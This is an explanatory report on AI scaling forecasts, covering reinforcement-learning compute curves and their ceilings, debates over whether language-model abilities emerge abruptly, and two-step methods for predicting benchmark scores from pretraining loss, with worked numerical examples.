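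| GPU-hours | (C_mid/C)^B | Share of total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10.6 | 9% | 0.239 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.423 |
| 25,000 | 0.21 | 83% | 0.568 |
| 50,000 | 0.065 | 94% | 0.618 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 98% | 0.636 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 99.96% | 0.645 |

In this example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by 0.21, and the next tenfold increase raises it by less than 0.01.

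Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run, leaving out the first 1,500, and then trained for another 50,000. The new points stayed close to the predicted curve. Refitting to all 100,000 hours raised the ceiling only from 0.645 to 0.655, less than the 0.02 margin the team had estimated from three repeats of a shorter run. A power law, the kind used for pretraining, did badly on the same data. Fitted to the first half of the run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. When the team left out the first 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74.

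The test only doubled the compute, a short extrapolation by the standards of pretraining, where Chinchilla used almost 200 times the largest budget behind its scaling law. A second run, on a larger model called Scout, extended the curve by a factor of 2.8. The method also needs a run that has already started to level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that most of their RL runs ended too early to show where the ceiling was, so they fitted straight lines instead.

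### What moves the ceiling

Khatri's team used most of their compute to compare training recipes. One of the largest improvements came from fixing a rounding problem. To save time, developers usually use one program to generate the model's attempts and another to update its parameters. These programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training formula divides one probability by the other, which makes it sensitive to small mismatches. Calculating the model's last layer at higher precision in both programs raised the fitted performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

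Both of those ceilings are extrapolations from runs of a few thousand GPU-hours. The gain also depended on the rest of the recipe. The team combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL. Removing the precision fix from it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Scout. Most other single changes to ScaleRL also left the ceiling within the margin of error and mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

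Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling, and larger batches had the same effect. A laboratory that chose its training recipe from short trials could therefore easily choose the wrong one. The larger model, Scout, reached a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and surpassed the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute.

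To study the effect of model size, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same RL recipe to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, training 63 models in all. The share of problems that a model got wrong fell as a power law in RL compute, and the exponent was larger for larger models. The exponent k followed the formula k = K/(1 + N₀/N), where N is the number of parameters and K and N₀ are constants, so it approaches K as models grow. Most of the improvement came below 32 billion parameters. Fits to the smaller models predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of learning well, and the same formula fitted Llama 3 models.

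Tan's formula is a power law in which errors keep falling toward zero, so if extended far enough, it also predicts a model that solves essentially every problem. The formula probably fits because the runs covered only the middle of a sigmoid, where a sigmoid and a power law look much alike. By the end of training, the best Qwen model solved about 59% of the held-out problems.

Tan and colleagues also found that RL tolerates repetition better than pretraining does. With the total amount of training held fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but using it 100 times caused overfitting. One likely reason is that the model writes new attempts at every pass, so it never trains on quite the same text twice. RL on maths improved results on other maths tests, from school exercises to competition problems, but it barely helped with code or science questions, and it made the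 larger models worse at logic puzzles.

The same amount of RL compute can give different results depending on how developers divide it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, varied the number of problems in each batch, the number of attempts at each problem and the number of updates to the model, in experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. As compute increased, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then levelled off, at 512 for a set of 6,000 fairly easy problems and at 256 for a set of 500. On the larger set, even 2,048 attempts brought no further gain. Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions to hard ones. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, add that the best division also depends on how the developer grades the answers, since a second model that checks each step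 uses some of the compute.

### How pretraining changes the RL curve

All of these experiments started RL from finished models, so they couldn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of RL. Shen and colleagues controlled both stages by using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

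With the same amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after RL, and ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzles solved (a rank correlation of up to 0.99). Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. As the compute budget grew, the best split gave a larger share to RL. For the model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

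The team also asked whether RL teaches a model anything new. RL clearly raised the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt. But the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed for the larger models, which suggests that RL often made existing abilities more reliable. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, and it also reinforced wrong moves.

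A smaller experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, showed the same links between pretraining and RL. Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. If the pattern holds at larger scale, forecasters can't treat the two stages as separate sources of progress, because better pretraining would also increase the gains from RL.

### A ceiling on one run

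The ceiling of about 0.65 on the pass rate in the ScaleRL result applies to one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with one recipe on one collection of maths problems. It is not a general limit on RL, because a larger model, longer attempts or a better recipe would each have a different ceiling. In the worked example, raising compute from 100,000 GPU-hours to infinity adds about 0.009 to the pass rate, while the precision fix added ten times as much to the ceiling of an early recipe.

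Laboratories change all of these things with every new model, so a forecaster would need to know how fast ceilings rise from one generation to the next. These experiments don't measure that. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work, and so far only the chess study offers something similar. The experiments are also much smaller than the training runs large laboratories can carry out. A data centre with 200,000 chips, such as the one that trained xAI's Grok 4, uses 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour.

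The difference in subject matter may be more important for AGI. Most of these language-model experiments used maths, where a program can check the answer in moments. If RL on maths does little for other skills, as Tan's results suggest, AI laboratories have to build training tasks for each kind of work, and the supply of good tasks could limit progress more than compute does. Khatri's team trained one model on maths and code together, and the pass rates for both followed predictable curves, but no comparable curve exists for work such as managing a project or running a laboratory experiment.

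### How fast RL spending grew

RL was at first a very small part of the cost of training a language model. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* estimates that the RL phase of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, cost only about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Khatri and colleagues report that RL for the related R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining.

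OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* warned that this growth couldn't last. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 20 months.

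RL compute may have caught up with pretraining compute even sooner. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 preprint from the University of Oxford, Ord judged that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

Ord explains that scaling up RL becomes much more expensive once it costs as much as pretraining. When RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or about 9%. When RL costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, or 5.5-fold. The early gains from RL therefore added little to the total cost, but Ord expected this cheap growth to end after another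 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL.

### Is RL too inefficient to keep scaling?

Ord's larger claim is that RL improves performance very little for the compute it uses. The evidence comes mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show its score on AIME, a maths competition, rising with RL compute and with inference compute, which lets the model think for longer before answering. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take a 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew roughly 10,000-fold.

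Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, which Ord treats as equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. For the same gain, RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute. Achieving another such step through RL would therefore take about a million times as much RL compute, which is far more than is feasible.

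The weakest part of this calculation is the assumed trade-off between training and inference compute. Ord cites Jones for it, but Jones found that in the game Hex, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute used during play. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in training compute would replace about a 225-fold increase in inference compute, and the required increase in RL would fall from a million-fold to about 50,000-fold. That is still impractical, but the estimate is rough, since the two answers differ by a factor of 20.

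Ord attributes the inefficiency to how little feedback RL provides. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in RL it may write tens of thousands of tokens before learning only whether the final answer was right. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the model nearly always fails, a point Dwarkesh Patel develops in *Bits per sample*. At a success rate of 1%, each attempt yields about 0.08 bits on average.

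This explains why RL needs a lot of compute, but not why its returns should diminish faster. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift right but keep its slope. For the slope to be lower, the inefficiency has to grow during training. That could happen if models write longer attempts as they improve, or if developers move on to longer tasks.

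Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that much of RL's benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model. But it points out that the slopes come from a handful of points on charts with few numbers on their axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri's comparison, the pass rate rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with an older recipe, although the comparison was at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a minor cost.

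Epoch AI also expects the cost of long answers to fall quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. But falling prices for existing abilities don't by themselves show that more RL will produce new ones.

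Labs have published too little about their RL spending in 2026 for anyone to check directly whether returns have fallen as Ord predicted. Other evidence from that year weakens the case for a general slowdown. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, which would leave longer thinking as the main way to turn compute into ability. But Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in February 2026.

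The chess study also suggests that a developer would scale pretraining along with RL, rather than multiply RL compute a million times on its own. In its projections, the best division of compute gave RL 20% to 28% of the total for models with 50 to 680 million parameters, and pretraining made up most of the rest. If large language models behave similarly, the slope Ord measured on o1 and o3 would understate what RL adds to models with better pretraining.

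## Do abilities appear abruptly as models grow?

Pretraining loss is averaged over many tokens and RL pass rates over many problems, and both follow curves that researchers can extrapolate at least a short way. But forecasting AGI also requires predicting particular abilities, and some of these have seemed to appear without warning.

### Scores that stayed at chance level

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published tests of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a few other models. In these examples, scores stay near chance as compute grows and then rise well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues argue that nobody could therefore have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

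Many of the examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one for the model to solve. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, and LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

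GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes, on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. But PaLM, which had much the same design, later beat chance after training with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

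Wei and colleagues thought better training data could lower these thresholds. This later happened on MMLU, where a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 after training on more and better-filtered text.

### The ten-token answer

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

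| Probability that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Probability that the whole answer is right (p¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Suppose a model must get ten independent steps right to complete a task, and gets each one right with probability p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of errors from five to two, but the model still fails the task nearly nine times out of ten. Raising p to 0.95 cuts the average to 0.5 and raises the score from 11% to 60%. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the score stays nearly flat and then rises sharply.

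Small tests exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.5, the model gets about one answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions, it therefore has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would make it appear to have no ability.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses the example of three-digit addition, for which published scores were 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer took three independent tokens, the chance of getting each token right would have been about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of 19 percentage points per doubling of model size from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and 13 points per doubling from 13 to 175 billion, where the scores appear to jump. The calculation is rough, because real tokens aren't independent and some sums have four digits, but it can account for the jump in scores without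 any sudden change in the model.

Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in another way. A model gets full marks if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option, and no marks otherwise. On a question with two options, the model's score goes from zero to full marks when the correct option's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of fully correct answers jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to get the right answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically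 with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Jason Wei had listed there appeared under one of two metrics, multiple-choice marking or an exact match with the correct text. Both metrics are very common, so some concentration was to be expected. The stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice marking disappeared when the same tasks were marked with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Some jumps may also have been luck, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give 88,000 combinations to search.

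Finally, the team created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs improved smoothly when the team measured their average error, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the team counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff. The team produced a similar jump in networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a series was right.

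Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, the team wrote more cautiously that some earlier claims appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### What a smoother metric leaves unexplained

For many tasks, only complete success is useful. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. A long chain of reasoning is similar, because one wrong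 step can make everything after it wrong.

Smoother metrics don't remove every jump. On a task where models converted phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the trend in the loss itself changed sharply. On some BIG-Bench tasks, metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as the strict ones.

Even when a smoother metric explains a jump, it may do so only afterwards. Wei and colleagues had already found in 2022 that loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still at chance level, but this didn't tell them when the scores would rise. To use the p¹⁰ formula in advance, a forecaster has to know how many steps a task involves and how reliable a future model will be at each one. The steps are obvious for arithmetic, but Barak points out that when no model has solved a task, nobody may know how to divide it into predictable parts. Researchers have since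 developed methods for predicting some jumps, but the Stanford experiments didn't test any of these methods.

### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and 28 smaller ones on up to 500 billion. All used the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

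On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and a Chinese set of exam questions. On these, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score gradually rose. A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size, because larger models trained on the same amount of text have lower loss.

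The threshold remained when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option instead of right-or-wrong marks. The Brier score improved before the threshold because the models became less confident in wrong answers, without learning which answers were right. On a question with four options, a model that always gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, where lower is better, and the models did no better than this before the threshold. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide the point at which a model starts to answer questions correctly, which weakens one of the Stanford team's tests.

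This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point. But the scores changed slope there rather than jumping, and the team found the threshold only by training models past it. The threshold loss of 2.2 also depends on their text and token vocabulary, so forecasters can't compare it directly with the losses of models trained on other text. Du and colleagues add that larger models may not have further thresholds.

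### The same training run, repeated

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run at each model size. Training depends partly on chance, because a random seed sets a model's starting parameters and often the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two separate groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

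The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at the smallest of three model sizes, 50% at the middle size and 80% at the largest. A lab that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing failure at the smallest size, success at the largest and a single jump between them. It could easily mistake a gradual change in the odds for a sharp threshold.

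Zhao and colleagues still found the two groups when they measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so strict marking hadn't created the groups. They also found one real threshold, with successful runs first appearing abruptly when models reached three layers or, in another series, a minimum width. Models had to be larger still before most runs succeeded.

To avoid training each language model from scratch, the team replaced part of the final layers of Qwen2.5 models with random numbers 80 times, each time retraining the models on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or above. Guessing gives 25%, so this experiment mainly shows whether a model learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer. Learning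 to do that can't fully explain the threshold Du's team found, because GSM8K has no answer options and scores on another multiple-choice test in their study improved smoothly.

Results also vary between complete training runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several tests differed greatly between seeds, even when the order of the data stayed the same. Training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how much chance affects results at that scale.

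Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of abrupt gains inside the Pythia models, a public family with checkpoints saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each that used different random seeds. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models usually learned earlier. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly.

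The rise coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses for its next prediction. To continue a repeated sequence, the model has to find the last place the current number appeared and copy what came next. The team took attention patterns from the model just after the ability appeared and inserted them into the model from just before. This closed most of the performance gap, which suggests that difficulty finding the right pattern had held the model back. However, each "capability" in these tests was a single prompt, so the result may not extend to broad abilities such as programming.

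### Many small skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that loss falls smoothly even if models learn each skill abruptly, because loss averages over a huge number of separate skills, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, such as continuing a numbered list. A skill that lowers loss by 2 on one token in a million lowers the average by only 0.000002, which is too little to notice.

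Once a model has learned the n most common skills, its loss above the floor is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, where a larger α means skills become rare more quickly. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. It grows more slowly with data, because rarer skills need more text. If a model has to see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of data. With α = 0.3, ten times the parameters would give ten times as many skills and halve the loss above the floor, while ten times the data would give 5.9 times as many skills and cut that loss by 41%.

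The team built an artificial dataset to check that this could happen. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask appeared far more often than the rarest. Networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss followed a power law.

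The pattern is less clear in real text. In the Pythia models, loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but loss on most tokens improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the tokens that improved gradually as depending on many skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise between training runs. They also tried to identify skills by grouping tokens that affected the network's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with a predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

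In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found more direct evidence of sudden learning beneath a smooth loss curve. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss fell at the same time, which showed that the model learned different digit positions separately. When they also separated the loss by the direction in which the parameters were moving, they could see the model learn to carry a digit. However, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cautions that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one skill or from several that the model learned together.

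The exact formula fits real scaling laws less well. It implies that the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters. In the refit of Chinchilla's formula, the exponent for parameters was 0.348, which would make the exponent for data 0.26, but the fitted value was 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also finds that the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training, and proposes alternatives in which skills are learned at different rates or depend on one another.

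Researchers could still use Michaud's model to forecast abilities if they could estimate how often each skill is useful in the training text. Performance on a task would improve gradually if the task's skills had very different frequencies, and suddenly if it depended on one skill or on several with similar frequencies. For most real tasks, nobody has a list of the required skills and their frequencies.

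### Sudden, unpredictable and new in kind

People use the word "emergent" for three claims, each of which can be true without the others. An ability may appear suddenly as a model grows, researchers may be unable to predict it, or the model may have begun to work in a qualitatively new way.

Abrupt changes can sometimes be predicted. Induction heads, for example, are attention patterns that let a model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They appear abruptly during training, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that estimates when, based on the batch size and the length of text the model sees at once. The timing hardly differed between three random seeds. An ability can also improve gradually and still surprise forecasters who expected progress to stop.

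Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object to calling sudden or surprising test scores "emergence". In the study of complex systems, they argue, the word means that a system has organised itself so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without tracking every molecule, and nothing about the flow has to appear suddenly. For a language model, the equivalent would be a compact internal representation that explains how it performs a task.

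Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, which is closer to what they mean by emergence than a jump in a benchmark score is. But other researchers found that the representation might be a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak. Krakauer and colleagues therefore consider even this case unproven. Baherwani's later experiments come closer to providing the evidence they want from inside the network, at least for simple copying tasks, because inserting the new attention patterns restored the ability.

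They also separate capability from intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt to a new kind of problem. Intelligence, in their view, means solving many problems with a few compact ideas, and they saw no proof of it in language models in 2025. This claim is about how models solve problems, so higher scores alone can't settle it.

### What matters for a forecast of AGI

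If AGI is defined by the work it can do, a system that did most jobs well through millions of separate skills would qualify, even without a new internal mechanism or compact ideas. The mechanism matters indirectly, because it affects how well test results carry over to unfamiliar work. A forecaster who relies on tests of short, familiar problems may expect AGI too early if models can't adapt what they have learned.

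Even if an ability appears suddenly, its date is not necessarily uncertain. If forecasters knew the loss at which an important ability would appear, they could estimate when models would reach that loss. The suddenness would still affect how much warning people had.

Unpredictability matters most, because it adds directly to the uncertainty about the date. By the refit Chinchilla formula, raising compute tenfold from Chinchilla's level lowers loss by about 0.05. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 1.4 years. If forecasters could place the loss at which an ability appears only within a range of 0.05, they would be uncertain about its date by at least 1.4 years, even with perfect forecasts of loss and compute. The next tenfold increase lowers loss by only 0.035, so the same range of loss would then cover more time.

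A flat score is also weak evidence that an ability is out of reach. GPT-3's result on Word in Context looked like a limit of its design, but more compute overcame it. However, a score at chance level doesn't show that more compute will help.

AGI covers so many kinds of work that jumps on individual tasks might average out, as they may in pretraining loss. They would not average out if many jobs depended on the same missing ability, such as staying reliable over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a task of 100 independent steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes can be less reliable at each step, so a forecast for long tasks also has to estimate how well models recover from errors.

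## Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They usually extrapolate loss from small models to the large one, as in the pretraining experiments, and then use a second curve to convert that loss into a test score. Forecasts of AGI that start from compute depend on the same two steps.

### From compute to loss to score

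Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give the standard formulas:

L = αC^(−β) + γ

score = a × σ(b(L − l₀)) + c

The first formula is a power law in compute, C, with a floor, γ. In the second, σ is the standard sigmoid and l₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise. The constant b sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls. The constant c is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between that score and the ceiling. Truong and colleagues measure L on the test's own correct answers instead of on general text.

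Suppose that a model with loss L scores 1/(1 + exp(40(L − 1.80))) on some test, and that researchers predict a loss of 1.85 for their next model, give or take 0.02. The central forecast for its score is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. At a loss of 1.87 the score would be 0.06, and at 1.83 it would be 0.23. An error of about 1% in the predicted loss therefore produces a fourfold range in the predicted score.

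| Predicted loss | Predicted score | Range if the loss is off by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| 1.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| 1.80 | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 1.70 | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Real errors in loss can be larger. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants predict a loss of 1.814 and the refit predicts 1.886. This sigmoid would convert those losses to scores of 36% and 3%.

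The date is less uncertain than the score. At that scale, an error of 0.02 in the loss corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in compute, or roughly seven months if compute grows fivefold a year. But this estimate assumes that researchers already know the second curve, which relates loss to score. A model with a loss of 2.00 would score 0.03% on the same test and would usually get none of 1,000 questions right. Researchers who had only trained models that weak could not tell whether scores would start to rise at a loss of 1.80 or 1.60.

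### GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known forecasts of this kind are OpenAI's, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

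OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate rather than the loss, using the formula −mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k). If the left-hand side is 4 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the typical pass rate rises from e^(−4), or 2%, to 14%, then 37%, then 61%.

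The team registered these predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Its published chart shows only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other five forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method also required the small models to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, so it could not predict abilities they lacked entirely.

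On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolation would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse than smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost. The final question breaks this pattern, for instance with a good bet that happened to lose. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they picked up the misleading pattern more quickly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

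Meta used the two-step method to forecast how its largest Llama 3 model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It trained small models with up to 10²² operations and extrapolated their loss on the correct answers to the largest model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. It then fitted a sigmoid curve to convert loss into a score. The forecast was only slightly too low.

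Only the first step extrapolated across the full 3,800-fold jump in compute. The second step extrapolated much less far, because Meta included its older Llama 2 models when fitting the sigmoid, and the largest of these had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The finished Llama 3 model also scored 96.9% on the test, near the sigmoid's ceiling, where errors in the loss have little effect on the predicted score.

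### Why the second step often fails

A model's multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option out of four. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

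The team followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the team rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, the correlation was that high for just 40% of questions. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened it further. Using the Brier score, one of the smoother metrics that Schaeffer had earlier proposed as a remedy for apparent jumps, did not restore it.

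These errors don't cancel out over a large test. As models grow, the right answer becomes more probable, but so do plausible wrong ones. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate scaling law to every wrong option of every question, though they don't know whether such laws would extrapolate. The problem is specific to multiple choice and doesn't arise when a model is tested by running a program it wrote.

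Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to see how often scores follow a simple law. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or stayed flat before a sudden rise. The 39% figure slightly understates how well the two-step method works, because the test required scores to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clean sigmoid would have counted as irregular.

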